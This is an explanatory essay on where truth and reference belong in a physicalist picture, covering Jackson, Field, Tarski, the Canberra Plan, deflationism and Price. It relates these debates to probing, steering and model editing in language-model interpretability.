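# Where truth and reference are located in neural networks

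## What it means to ask where truth and reference are

The sentence "Paris is in France" is true, and its first word refers to a city. Truth and reference are semantic properties, which sentences, thoughts and perhaps some states of machines have because of what they represent. A complete chemical description of the printed sentence would cover pigment and paper fibre, but not the fact that the sentence is true or about Paris. Philosophers therefore ask where such properties belong in a purely physical account of the world, which Frank Jackson named the location problem. People who study artificial neural networks ask a similar-sounding question when they look inside language models for states that differ between true and false statements, or that indicate which person or object a text is about. It is not obvious that the two inquiries have much in common beyond the word "where".

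The sentence "Paris is in France" can take three forms: ink on a page, a pattern of firing neurons in someone who is thinking that Paris is in France, and the numbers a language model computes while it processes the words. If all three are true, they are true partly because of geography. If France ceded Paris to Belgium, all three would become false without any change in the ink, neurons or numbers. Their truth also depends on each one representing Paris as being in France, and the three cases differ in this respect.

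Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, observe that a book can be about Paris, while Paris is not about anything. They argue that a line of ink is about Napoleon because it serves as a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and wish to communicate about him. On this view, the ink's aboutness comes from minds.

The ink got its subject from the speakers' thoughts, so explaining the neurons in the same way would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the usual assumption that the sign "%" gets its meaning from a shared convention, while thoughts have meaning without one. Philosophers disagree about what gives thoughts their meaning. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny that thoughts have a special, original kind of aboutness.

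A language model fits neither account well. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a computer that answers questions using an encyclopedia loaded into it. On the traditional view, the computer's states mean something only because people use it as a tool. But people wrote every entry in that encyclopedia, whereas the numbers inside a trained network came from an automatic process run on text that people had written. No convention makes a given list of those numbers stand for Paris. One could say that the numbers have meaning borrowed indirectly from people, or something closer to what neurons have, or no meaning at all.

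### Two senses of "where"

Someone who asks where a property is may want to know which physical facts give something that property. These facts may be spread over a wide area and a long history. The question may also be about which part of a mechanism carries or computes something, so that damaging or altering that part would change what the mechanism does.

A banknote shows that the question about the world can have an answer when the question about parts has none. On the philosopher John Searle's account, as *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* (2024) summarises it, a piece of paper counts as money because people collectively recognise it as such. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *What is Money?*, reject that account and propose one closer to standard economic theory. On either account, a ten-pound note gets its value largely from facts about people. That value has no position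 on the paper, as the ink does. It does not even need the paper, since one objection to Searle, in the exchange *The Construction of Social Reality*, is that the money in a bank account has no comparable physical object underneath it.

A property can depend on the outside world and still have a position inside the thing that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* gives an example from Donald Davidson. A patch of damaged skin is sunburn only if solar radiation caused it, so an identical patch with a different cause would not be sunburn, yet the sunburn is on the skin. A semantic property might be like sunburn, or it might be like the value of a banknote, which has no position in the note. The difference matters to anyone who looks for that property inside a network.

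Dennett and Haugeland describe a vending machine for which the questions of where a state is and what makes it an error have different answers. An American vending machine enters a physical state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. If the machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa for some years matched the quarter in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, a quarter-balboa puts it into the same state. But in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the American quarter is a slug, so different occasions count as mistakes although the mechanism hasn't changed. On their account, the shared intention of the people who designed, built, owned and used the machine made it a quarter-detector in the first place. A technician with a wiring diagram could find the parts that realise Q but could not tell from the diagram alone when Q is an error.

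### Truth value, reference, content and vehicle

The truth value of a sentence is whether it is true or false. Reference is the relation between an expression, or a state, and the thing it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* connects the two with an argument that also works for sentences about Paris. "Paris is in France" is true and "London is in France" is false. The sentences differ only in the name, so the name must account for the difference in truth value, most obviously through the city it refers to. The reference of "is in France" must then combine with an object to give a truth value, so it is a function that returns "true" for Paris or Lyon and "false" for London.

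Reference cannot be the whole of meaning, though. The same entry uses an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which every animal with a heart has kidneys and vice versa. The two predicates pick out the same animals, but "all animals with hearts have hearts" is trivial and "all animals with hearts have kidneys" is informative. A person could believe the first and have no opinion about the second. The same problem arises for whole sentences. "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" have the same truth value, but a child might believe one and never have heard of the other. So a sentence must also have a content, which is what it represents to be so. Philosophers often call this content a proposition.

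If an internal state of a neural network carried only a truth value, it would be the same for "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", which are both true. It therefore could not, by itself, represent that Paris is in France.

The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content. The ink, the firing pattern and the model's numbers are three vehicles that may all carry the same content. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, have not always distinguished vehicle from content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature", a popular term in the field, sometimes names a component of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Which contents a model can represent and which of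 its parts represent them are different questions, and may well need different experiments.

Another distinction is between semantic theories, which assign meanings to expressions, and metasemantic theories, which explain what gives expressions those meanings. The Stanford entry compares them to two anthropologists, one who records which actions a community considers rude at the table and one who asks how any set of table manners comes to govern a group. If a resident of Paris, Texas, writes "Paris is in France" and means her home town, her sentence is false, although it looks the same as the true sentence about the French capital. It is a semantic fact that her word "Paris" refers to the Texan town. A metasemantic theory would explain what makes it refer to that town, presumably something about her intentions and local usage.

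The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics* notes that not everyone accepts this distinction as principled, but it is useful here even if it turns out to be rough. A researcher who labels an internal state "true" or "Paris" has written something like a dictionary entry for it, which gives the state's meaning without explaining why it has that meaning.

### Inside a transformer

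Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose basic training task is to predict how a text continues. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other words in the context, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the result (Budding 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). After the last block, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the most likely next token should be "Paris".

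Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer and token for a particular input. Anything the model learned about Paris from its training text has to be in the weights, while what it computes about the current sentence is in the activations.

Each token position also has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. In the usual design, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Paris" cannot reflect how the sentence will end. The vector at "France" can draw on the whole sentence, which is why experimenters studying whole statements often measure the vector at the last token.

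A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A real residual stream has thousands of numbers per token, but three are enough to show how a probe works. Suppose a model produced the vectors below at the last token of four statements (the numbers are invented).

| Statement | Truth value | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
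| Rome is in Italy | true | (0, 3, 2) | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | false | (1, 0, 1) | −1 |
| Rome is in France | false | (0, 1, 2) | −1 |

No single number separates the true statements from the false ones. The first, for example, is 3 and 0 for the true pair and 1 and 0 for the false pair. But adding the first two numbers and subtracting 2 gives a score that is positive for both true statements and negative for both false ones. This calculation is a linear probe. Its score is w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is (1, 1, 0) and b is −2. The experimenter trains a probe by finding a w and a b that work on labelled examples, then checks them on statements not used in training. The vector w defines a direction in activation space, the space of all the vectors the model could produce at that point. Moving an activation along that direction raises the score.

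The same four vectors also encode the city. The third number is 1 for statements about Paris and 2 for statements about Rome, so a second probe with w = (0, 0, 1) could read off the city. According to Williams and colleagues, many interpretability researchers suspect that real networks store many features in the same vectors, each as a direction spread over many neurons and nearly perpendicular to the others.

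A successful probe for truth may have found something else that correlates with truth. In the toy case, the true statements also pair each city with the country that most often appears beside it in print, so the four examples can't distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for familiar pairings. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes the general point that an internal state may covary with many things at once, and that correlation alone does not determine which of them the state represents. Engineers call almost any internal encoding a "representation", which is fine for engineering. Philosophers usually require more, including that the state play the right kind of role in the system.

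A powerful probe can also supply the information itself. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a German-speaking mind-reader who watches the brain of someone unable to pick out German verbs. The mind-reader could combine the brain's responses to various letter combinations into a pattern that occurs whenever a verb appears, but all the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's. Using simple probes, such as linear ones, reduces this danger.

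A stronger check is an intervention, in which experimenters change an activation and observe what happens to the output. They can delete part of the activation (ablation), replace it with the corresponding part from another input (patching) or push it along a chosen direction (steering). In the toy case, adding (1, 1, 0) to the activation for "Paris is in Italy" gives (2, 1, 1). Its score rises from −1 to 1, and the third number still indicates Paris. If the model's answer to that statement changes from "false" to "true", the direction plausibly helps produce the answer. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the rest of the network does not use, at least for this task.

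Researchers can also alter the weights, so that the change lasts from one input to the next. Budding discusses a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model to associate the Eiffel Tower with Berlin instead of Paris. The model then produced text in which a walk to the tower goes past the Brandenburg Gate. An edit with such knock-on effects is much better evidence than a correlation that the experimenters had found parts that matter to the model's behaviour. But it is still evidence about mechanism, and doesn't show what those parts stand for. An engineer could likewise force the vending machine into state Q with a screwdriver and get a drink every time without learning whether Q stood for a quarter or a balboa.

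## Jackson's location problem for semantic properties

Frank Jackson opens *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) by describing what he calls serious metaphysics. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a seminar handout on the book, explains that a theory of this kind claims to be complete and tries to account for everything using a limited number of basic notions. The relevant example here is physicalism, the view that our world is entirely physical. Descartes's dualism and Berkeley's idealism also count, though they use different basic notions.

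A physicalist's short list of basic properties leaves out most of what people talk about. It might include mass and charge, but it won't include density, pain or truth. Because a physicalist claims that her theory is complete, she can't simply add the missing properties. She has to either locate each one, by showing that the physical facts already account for it, or eliminate it, by denying that anything has it.

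Density is an easy case. A block with a mass of 6 kilograms and a volume of 2 litres has a density of 3 kilograms per litre. Density is a different property from mass and volume, but someone who has recorded the mass and volume of everything has no further facts about density to add. *Jackson Notes* (Brandom, 2006) describes the idea that density is no additional feature of reality as particularly important to Jackson's motivation.

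Truth and reference are harder to locate, and Jackson puts them first. If he says "Grass is green" aloud, he produces a pattern of sound that is true, and he asks where, if anywhere, its truth, content and reference appear among the physical facts about it. (Price (2009), in *The Semantic Foundations of Metaphysics*, quotes the passage but disputes its framing of the problem.) Denying that these properties exist looks awkward, since someone who holds that nothing is true can hardly offer that claim as true. Jackson expects to locate them instead, and predicts an account that mentions masses, shapes, causal chains, the behavioural dispositions of language users and evolutionary history, but uses no word for truth, reference or meaning.

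### Why a list of references is not enough

Hartry Field had made much the same demand 26 years earlier. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, coins the name "semanticalism" for the view that some semantic facts have no explanation in other terms. As a physicalist, he rejects this view. He draws a comparison with biology. If one of a woman's sons has haemophilia and the other does not, biologists look for a physical difference between the two egg cells, and aren't satisfied with saying that one cell had the haemophilia gene. But physicalists reject the phrase "has the same soul as", which believers in reincarnation use, rather than look for a chemical basis for it.

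In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define "true" for certain formal languages without leaving any semantic word undefined. Karl Popper, among others, concluded that this made truth scientifically respectable. Field argues that Tarski had only reduced truth to reference, and had not explained reference at all.

A very small language is enough to show the problem. It has two names, "pa" and "ro", and one predicate, "fra", which speakers put after a name to make a sentence. Truth in this language needs one rule:

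- A sentence consisting of a name and "fra" is true if and only if "fra" applies to what the name refers to.

Further rules for "not" and "and" would extend this to infinitely many sentences. Field thinks rules of this kind are valuable, because they explain how the truth of a whole sentence depends on its parts. But the rule uses "applies" and "refers", which are semantic words. Tarski's own method removes them with a list:

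- "pa" refers to Paris, and "ro" refers to Rome.
- "fra" applies to a thing if and only if that thing is in France.

Putting the list into the rule gives a definition of truth for the two sentences. A sentence is true if and only if it is "pa fra" and Paris is in France, or it is "ro fra" and Rome is in France. The definition contains no semantic words, and it correctly classifies "pa fra" as true and "ro fra" as false.

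Field objects to the list with an example from chemistry. The valence of an element is a whole number that indicates how it combines with other elements. A chemist of the late nineteenth century could have "defined" valence by listing +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur and so on through the elements. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained what about a potassium atom gives potassium its valence. Chemists explained this in the early twentieth century, when they traced valence to the structure of atoms. Had they failed, Field says, scientists would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism, even with the list. He adds that if such a list were enough, one could also reconcile witchcraft with physicalism by listing every witch and her victims, provided the witches cast only finitely many spells.

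The list definition for the small language has the same problem. If its speakers name Berlin "ber", the rule for truth still works, but the list needs a new entry, just as the valence list would for a newly discovered element. And if the speakers had always used "pa" for Rome, "pa fra" would have been false. The list definition would still make it true, because it pairs "pa" with Paris without mentioning how speakers use the word, and Paris would still have been in France.

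A longer list covering every possible language would not help either. Pruss (2009) points out that we would already need the concept of valence to work out which entries belong on a general list of valences, one that covers worlds with a different chemistry. He finds the same flaw in Tarski's definition of what it is for a predicate to apply to something, although the flaw is hidden in special cases. A language with one predicate is presumably such a case, because its list has only one entry.

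Field hoped that the causal theories of reference Saul Kripke and others were then developing would supply part of what was missing. He also admitted that he could not say exactly what a real reduction requires, beyond getting the right answer in every actual case.

### Entry by entailment

Jackson proposes that a property has a place in the physicalist's account only if the physical facts entail the facts about that property. His argument starts from what it means for an account to be complete. Three coordinates do not completely specify a position in space and time, because the position can vary while those three stay fixed. But mass and volume do completely specify density, because density can't vary unless one of them does. Philosophers say that density supervenes on mass and volume. In general, A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B.

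Jackson argues that physicalists are committed to the claim that any minimal physical duplicate of our world duplicates it in every respect. A minimal physical duplicate is a possible world with all the same physical things, properties, relations and laws, and nothing beyond what those require. The word "minimal" excludes worlds that have our physics plus something extra, such as ghosts. Physicalists can allow that such worlds are possible, because they deny only that ours is one of them.

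Jackson's own argument concerns psychology. With a sentence about reference in place of a psychological one, it goes as follows:

1. If physicalism is true, every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect.
2. Let Φ be the complete physical description of our world, ending with "and that is all". Φ is true in our world and its minimal physical duplicates, and false everywhere else.
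3. Let S be any true sentence about reference, such as "The French name 'Paris' refers to a city on the Seine".
4. A world where S is false differs from ours in some respect. By premise 1, if physicalism is true, that world is not a minimal physical duplicate, so Φ is false there too.
5. So if physicalism is true, S is true in every world where Φ is true. In other words, Φ entails S.

The list for the small language does nothing to meet this requirement, because the statement that "pa" refers to Paris is one of the truths that Φ has to entail. But the requirement is weaker than a demand for a definition, since Φ can entail that the sentence is true even if no formula in the language of physics is equivalent to "true". Field, too, found it hard to take seriously any version of physicalism on which every acceptable predicate has such a formula.

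Brandom has two complaints about premises 1 and 2. He thinks premise 1 is very weak because it applies only to physical duplicates of our world, and a world in which he parked in a different space yesterday is not a physical duplicate. The premise is therefore consistent with nobody in that world having any thoughts. Jackson knows that some physicalists claim more, but he thinks the weak version is enough for his purposes.

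Brandom's other complaint, about "and that is all", is more serious. If the phrase means only that there are no further physical facts, the language of physics can express it. But Jackson needs it to mean that nothing is true, in any possible vocabulary, beyond what the physical facts require, and Brandom doubts that the language of physics can express that. Jackson stipulates that the description remains purely physical when the clause is added. *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, his later paper with David Chalmers, states the clause separately from the physical description, which is at least more open about how much is being assumed. The argument fails without some such clause, because the physical description alone is also true in the world with ghosts.

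Supervenience has another weakness, which Jackson himself came to stress. Some theists believe that God exists necessarily. If they are right, God's existence supervenes on the physical facts because it can't vary at all, but these theists are not physicalists. Jackson's *Physicalism and the A Priori* therefore describes physicalism about the mind as the view that mental properties are identical with properties that one can specify without using mental concepts. Jackson's model is a fuel gauge, whose pointer carries information about the fuel in the tank because of the way it varies with the amount of fuel. The details are controversial, but the right account will not need the word "information". A similar account of reference would specify a relation between words and things without using the word "refers", which is close to what Field wanted when he took chemistry as a model.

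### From entailment to analysis

The conclusion so far is only that every world with our physics has our semantic facts. Jackson also believes that someone with the full physical description could, in principle, deduce the semantic facts a priori, that is, without further observation. Yablo reconstructs this step in *Red, Bitter, Best*, a critical notice of the book. On Jackson's view, to understand a sentence is to know how its truth condition depends on context, including which possible world is actual. If physicalism is true, a physical description can supply all the relevant context. A person who has all the physical information, and who understands both the physical sentences and "'pa' refers to Paris", would then have everything needed to deduce that sentence from the physical ones.

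To find reference among the physical facts, one needs a description of what to look for, which Jackson gets through conceptual analysis. He compares this to a bounty hunter's use of a handbill. The hunter is looking for a man, not a piece of paper, but won't get far without studying the description on it. Jackson draws his description from the ordinary understanding of the word "reference". He asks what people would say about various possible cases and looks for the hypothesis that best makes sense of their answers.

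The method for turning that understanding into a definition comes from the philosopher David Lewis. It is central to what philosophers call the Canberra Plan, which Majeed (2018) traces to papers by Lewis from 1970 and 1972 and to Jackson's work of the 1990s. First one collects the commonplaces in which a term appears. For "refers" they might include these (a real collection would be much longer):

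- A sentence consisting of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.
- When people have had a good look at something and have no reason to lie, what they say about it is mostly true.
- A name usually refers to something that its users have dealt with, either directly or through the people they learned the name from.

The next step replaces "refers to", "applies to" and "is true" with the unknowns R, A and T. Under the resulting definition, the commonplaces hold for exactly one trio R, A and T, and reference is the R in that trio. The definition is not circular, even though the first commonplace explains truth by reference, because it defines all three terms at once by their places in the commonplaces. Words such as "lie" and "name" would need similar treatment before a physicalist could accept the definition.

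After that the work is empirical. Suppose investigators find that a chain of learning and use, C, leads from current uses of "pa" back to people who dealt with Paris, and that C is the relation that makes the commonplaces true. It follows that "pa" refers to Paris. The investigators needed observation to find C, but only the definition for the final step. The result goes beyond Field's list because it identifies what connects the word with the city, and it would be different if the speakers' history were different.

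A definition of this kind needs the pattern to have exactly one solution. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, raises a difficulty for Jackson's treatment of moral words: a set of commonplaces weak enough to guarantee a solution may have several. The same difficulty arises for reference. In the small language, "pa" stands for Paris, "ro" stands for Rome, and "fra" applies to Paris but not Rome. If we swap the two cities throughout, "pa" stands for Rome, "ro" stands for Paris, and "fra" applies to Rome but not Paris. "Pa fra" is still true and "ro fra" is still false. The first two commonplaces can't rule out the swap, because they constrain reference only through the truth of whole sentences. Only the third, about what the speakers have dealt with, gives a reason to prefer the original assignment.

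### Objections to the a priori step

Many physicalists accept that the physical facts necessitate all the others but deny that anyone could deduce the others a priori. They often rely on Kripke's argument that some necessary truths are known only through experience. For example, water is necessarily H2O, but it took experiments to find that out. Perhaps the link between physics and reference is also necessary but knowable only through experience.

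Jackson replies that the water example is missing a premise. "Water covers 70 per cent of the Earth" does not follow a priori from "H2O covers 70 per cent of the Earth" alone, but it does if we add "H2O is the watery stuff", where "watery" is short for drinkable, filling the oceans, falling from the sky and so on. Speakers knew that water was the watery stuff long before they knew any chemistry. Jackson points out that nobody thinks the chemists who established that water is H2O also needed an experiment to show that the watery stuff was water.

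In the book, Jackson explains the example by assigning each sentence two sets of possible worlds. For "Water covers most of the Earth", the first set contains the worlds where H2O covers most of the Earth, because our watery stuff is H2O. The second contains every world in which the sentence would be true if that world turned out to be the actual one, including worlds where some other watery liquid fills the oceans. A speaker can grasp the second set without knowing any chemistry, and Jackson's a priori claims concern this set.

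Jackson's reply is persuasive about water, where speakers agree fairly well on what the word is for. But Yablo doubts that, in general, understanding a sentence gives people as much as Jackson needs. A mathematician who knows what an even number is and what a sum of two primes is still can't tell whether every even number above 2 is such a sum (Goldbach's conjecture). Similarly, someone might know what it is for a world to contain pain, and what it is for a world to be physically like ours, without being able to see that every world physically like ours contains pain. If understanding "there is pain" required being able to sort physically described worlds into those with pain and those without, Yablo says, then ordinary speakers who can't do this wouldn't understand the sentence.

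Yablo also considers two people who have the same physical description but classify it differently. One identifies pain with a type of brain event because that keeps the theory simple, and the other holds that the two merely occur together. Jackson seems forced to say that they mean different things by "pain", although they think they disagree about pain itself. Two philosophers who knew every physical fact about a word's users but disagreed about what the word refers to would be in the same position. Yablo suggests that the statements linking physics to such matters are closer to "truths of reasonableness" than to truths of reason. Truths of reasonableness record what people with similar judgement find sensible to say. Jackson is less troubled than most by differences of this kind. When a critic says what "we" would call water in some odd case, Jackson asks what entitles the critic to speak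 for everyone, and adjusts the definition to fit each speaker.

The handout also objects that ordinary opinion may be wrong about reference, just as the handbill may be wrong about the wanted man. Jackson grants that ordinary opinion can be revised, but holds that anyone who gives up too much of it has changed the subject. The handout answers that ordinary opinion can limit what counts as reference without defining it. Majeed, drawing on the history of science, goes further and argues that neither Jackson's kind of analysis nor the kind usual in the Canberra Plan can do what serious metaphysics requires.

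Brandom worries that a purely physical description would not let us pick out the behavioural dispositions of language users, which may seem a promising basis for reference. The language of physics describes only particles and forces, and at that level even the disposition to say "ouch" after stubbing a toe would not be visible as a single pattern. Older reductionists used definitions to link the vocabulary of behaviour to that of physics. Jackson has given up that sort of definition, and Brandom asks what replaces it.

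These objections weaken the claim that the entailment can be known a priori much more than they weaken the entailment itself. Yablo expects few people to be surprised by the entailment. A physicalist who accepts it but rejects the a priori step still holds that the physical facts settle what every word refers to. But she can no longer be sure that knowing enough physics and thinking carefully about the word "refers" would let someone work out how.

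### How wide the physical basis may be

The description Φ covers a whole world and its history, so Jackson's argument doesn't limit which physical facts help make a particular sentence true or a particular word refer. He expects these facts to include causal chains and evolutionary history, both of which lie mostly outside any speaker's head. *Physicalism and the A Priori* makes the general point that much of how a person is consists in how that person is related to the world.

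Jackson illustrates what this means for reference with his version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story. Fred lives beside a lake, and on Monday he says that there is plenty of water out there. During the night someone moves him to Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and behaves the same to him. On Tuesday he says the same thing. Many philosophers judge that he is now wrong, because his word still refers to H2O. Jackson thinks this may well be so, if Fred uses "water" for the watery stuff he has mostly been in contact with. If Fred stays long enough, that stuff will be XYZ, and his word will come to refer to it.

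On this account, Fred's word "water" refers to H2O partly because of a lake and his years of drinking from it and looking at it. Examining his brain at a single time could reveal the state he is in when he says "water", but not which of the two liquids he has mostly dealt with. So the reference of his word has a place in the physical account of the world, as Jackson requires, but is not located in any part of Fred. The entailment thesis leaves open whether some part of his brain carries the content of his thought about the lake.

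## The objection that truth and reference are not properties to be located

Field and Jackson assume that physicalists have to explain truth and reference. Deflationists think there is very little to explain. On their view, "true" and "refers" name no substantial property or relation, and people use these words mainly to restate or generalise what someone has said. If that is right, a physicalist who has explained why snow is white does not also have to explain why "Snow is white" is true.

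### Quine and disquotation

Quine put the idea briefly in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970): to call the sentence "Snow is white" true is to call snow white. Quotation marks let a speaker talk about the sentence, and adding "is true" cancels them, so that she is talking about snow again. Quine therefore called "true" a device of disquotation. The same pattern covers any statement the speaker understands, and a similar one covers names:

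- "Paris is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in France.
- "Paris" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is Paris.

The word "true" also lets a speaker endorse many statements at once, which makes it hard to give up. Suppose a witness makes 200 statements and a juror believes them all. Without "true", the juror would have to say that if the witness said the car was red then the car was red, that if the witness said it was raining then it was raining, and so on for all 200. With it, the juror can just say "Everything the witness said is true", even after forgetting half of the statements.

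Deflationists therefore see nothing missing from a Tarski-style list of what each name refers to. They can answer Field's comparison with valence by pointing out that chemists needed valence to explain how elements combine, so they had reason to look for something underlying it. Deflationists think reference has no comparable role in explanation. Field later adopted a deflationary view.

The other complaint about the list, that it ignores how speakers use their words, is harder to dismiss. If English speakers had used "white" for the colour of coal, "Snow is white" would have been false. Yet if calling that sentence true is just calling snow white, the sentence would still have been true, because snow would have been the same colour. Deflationists usually reply that a speaker applies "true" to sentences as she actually understands them, so she must translate the imagined speakers' English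 before she can judge it. They then have to explain what makes a translation correct without mentioning reference. Many appeal to similarities in how the two communities use their words, but a general theory of such similarities would take a lot of work to develop.

### Price's argument from words to things

Huw Price turned deflationism into an objection to the whole location programme, first in "Naturalism without Representationalism" (2004) and then in the 2009 paper that takes up Jackson's question about "Grass is green". Price uses the term "placement problems" for what Jackson calls "location problems". *Metaphysics — Low in Price, High in Value* (Legg and Giladi 2018) describes how Price illustrates such a problem with a child's sticker book. The stickers are the sentences people accept, and the page shows the world as science describes it. The child has to match each sticker to something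 in the scene, but there seem to be more stickers than places. "Stealing is wrong", for instance, has no obvious place.

Price's argument has five steps:

1. A placement problem begins with uses of words. People talk about wrongness, numbers or meaning, and a naturalist cannot see what in the scientific picture they are talking about.
2. To turn this puzzle about the word "wrong" into a puzzle about wrongness itself, the naturalist must assume that the word stands for something. Price calls this assumption the semantic ladder.
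3. The assumption helps only if standing for something is a substantial relation between words and things.
4. Deflationists deny that there is any such relation.
5. So the search for the thing behind the word depends on a theory of language that the searcher has not yet defended.

Price (1998), in *Ramsey, Reference and Reductionism*, a draft that the later papers draw on, explains why the relation has to be substantial. Suppose a physicalist argues that everything is physical because every term that refers refers to something physical. If reference is a real relation, that premise might support the conclusion. But for a deflationist, "the term 'wrongness' refers to something physical" is only a roundabout way of saying that wrongness is physical, so the premise would just restate the conclusion.

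Price criticizes what he calls object naturalism, the view that philosophy should study the natural world because nothing else exists. He prefers subject naturalism, which begins with what science tells us about human beings, including how they use language. He thinks subject naturalism comes first because the scientific study of speakers might not find the word-world relation that object naturalists need. *Two Readings of Representationalism* gives three reasons for doubting that it will: the appeal of deflationism, Stephen Stich's challenges to basing metaphysics on semantics, and a circularity that arises when the method is applied to semantic words.

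A subject naturalist asks what people do with "Stealing is wrong". Perhaps they use it to dissuade children from stealing. Expressivists about ethics accept an account of this kind, so they do not look for a moral fact that the sentence represents. A review of *Naturalism without Mirrors*, Price's collected papers, explains that most expressivists are local, meaning that they treat moral talk as special and take other talk to describe the world. Price is a global expressivist, who thinks a theory cannot rely on the distinction between descriptive and non-descriptive talk. If an account of use can explain why people call moral sentences true, he sees no need for a different account of "true" in chemistry.

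The first step is the easiest to resist. A physicalist who wonders how density fits in with mass and volume can ask about density directly, without a theory of the word "density". Jackson's requirement that the physical facts entail all the others does not obviously need such a theory either. When he says that the physical description entails "Snow is white", a deflationist can take him to mean that snow is white in every minimal physical duplicate of our world. *Anti-Representationalism, Naturalism, and Placement Metaphysics* attributes to Price the claim that object naturalism necessarily lapses once representationalism is rejected, and notes that others have recently challenged his argument. The challenge looks right for density, but it is less clearly right for truth and reference, because there the relation in dispute is also what Jackson wants to locate.

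### Whether Jackson's method can be applied to reference

Peter Menzies and Price press this point in "Is Semantics in the Plan?" (2009). The title refers to the Canberra Plan, whose second stage is to search science for whatever fits the commonplaces about a term. According to a review of *Conceptual Analysis and Philosophical Naturalism*, the volume that contains their chapter, Menzies and Price give the plan's supporters an unpleasant choice between accepting that the plan cannot be applied to semantic notions and giving up its second stage.

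Price traces the difficulty to a change in an older argument. In the 1960s David Lewis and David Armstrong independently argued for physicalism about the mind along these lines:

- Pain is the state with a certain causal role (roughly, injury causes it and it causes wincing).
- Some brain state has that causal role.
- So pain is that brain state.

The second premise gets its support from the principle that every event has a physical cause. But a plan for everything people talk about can't rely on causal roles, since some of what they talk about may have none. Price suggests that reference, or a related notion such as truthmaking, has to take the place of causation:

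- Wrongness is what "wrongness" refers to.
- "Wrongness" refers to something physical.
- So wrongness is something physical.

The trouble comes when the term is "reference" itself, because to find out what it refers to, an investigator would already have to know which relation between a word and a thing counts as referring. Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, compares the task to an equation with too many variables and connects it to Putnam's argument that reassigning words to different things can leave the truth of every sentence unchanged.

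How serious this problem is depends on whether anyone needs the semantic version. Price does not object to the causal version, and in 1998 he admitted that he did not know whether anyone was fairly committed to the semantic one. A Canberra planner can also identify reference with whatever chain of learning and use fits the commonplaces about reference, without asking what the word "reference" refers to. But she does have to address that question if someone asks why fitting the commonplaces settles the matter, since her answer is that the fit shows what the word picks out.

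Even then, the circle is not necessarily vicious. An anatomist uses her eyes to study how eyes work, and this doesn't make her results less reliable. But she could not use them to convince someone who doubted that anybody could see. Similarly, a planner may rely on reference while investigating it, but not while arguing with someone who doubts that there are determinate facts about reference. Price (2014) still maintains in *Representationalism Revisited*, a reply to Diego Lawler and Eleonora Orlando, that the object naturalist's general method cannot handle semantic vocabulary.

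### Boghossian's charge of incoherence

In "The Status of Content" (1990), Paul Boghossian argued that nobody can coherently deny that sentences have truth conditions. A sentence's truth condition is what has to be so for the sentence to be true. One way to deny that there are any is to say that every claim of the form "this sentence has that truth condition" is false. But a false claim is one whose truth condition is not met, so anyone who says this presupposes that those claims have truth conditions.

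The other way is to say that such claims are neither true nor false, because they do not state facts. This requires a notion of truth on which some meaningful declarative sentences are neither true nor false. Quine's device doesn't provide one, since it works for any declarative sentence the speaker understands. So a philosopher who says that talk about truth doesn't state facts has to use the substantial notion of truth she wanted to reject.

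Price replies that he does not deny that words refer. He distinguishes a theory that says words do not refer from one that does not use the notion of reference to explain anything, and he offers the second kind. Legg and Giladi report that he compares this to the position of evolutionary biologists who do not believe that God created the species. Those biologists explain where species came from without mentioning God, so their theory does not include the sentence "God did not create the species". Similarly, Price wants to explain how people use "true" without relying on a substantial notion of truth, and he can still call sentences true in the everyday way.

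This reply probably escapes the incoherence, but it also weakens the objection to Jackson, because a theorist who says nothing about reference has not shown that there is no such relation. Price can say that a good account of language doesn't need reference, but his theory doesn't entitle him to say that Jackson is looking for something that doesn't exist. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether language and behaviour can be explained without truth and reference.

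### What truth adds to conversation

Price thinks there is more to say about "true" than disquotation. In "Truth as Convenient Friction" he argued against Richard Rorty, who saw no practical difference between aiming at truth and aiming at justified belief. Price revisits the dispute in his 2026 paper. He distinguishes three norms for assertion: a speaker should be sincere, have good grounds, and say something true. To find out what the norm of truth adds, he imagines a community, the Mo'ans, who recognise only the other two.

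Suppose one Mo'an says that the bridge is safe and another says that it isn't. Both are sincere, and each has good grounds by her own standards. Neither has broken a rule that the Mo'ans recognise, so they have nothing to argue about. It is as if each had only reported her own opinion. Price calls truth "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another." Speakers with a norm of truth take the disagreement to show that one of them is at fault, which gives them a reason to keep talking or to go and look at the bridge.

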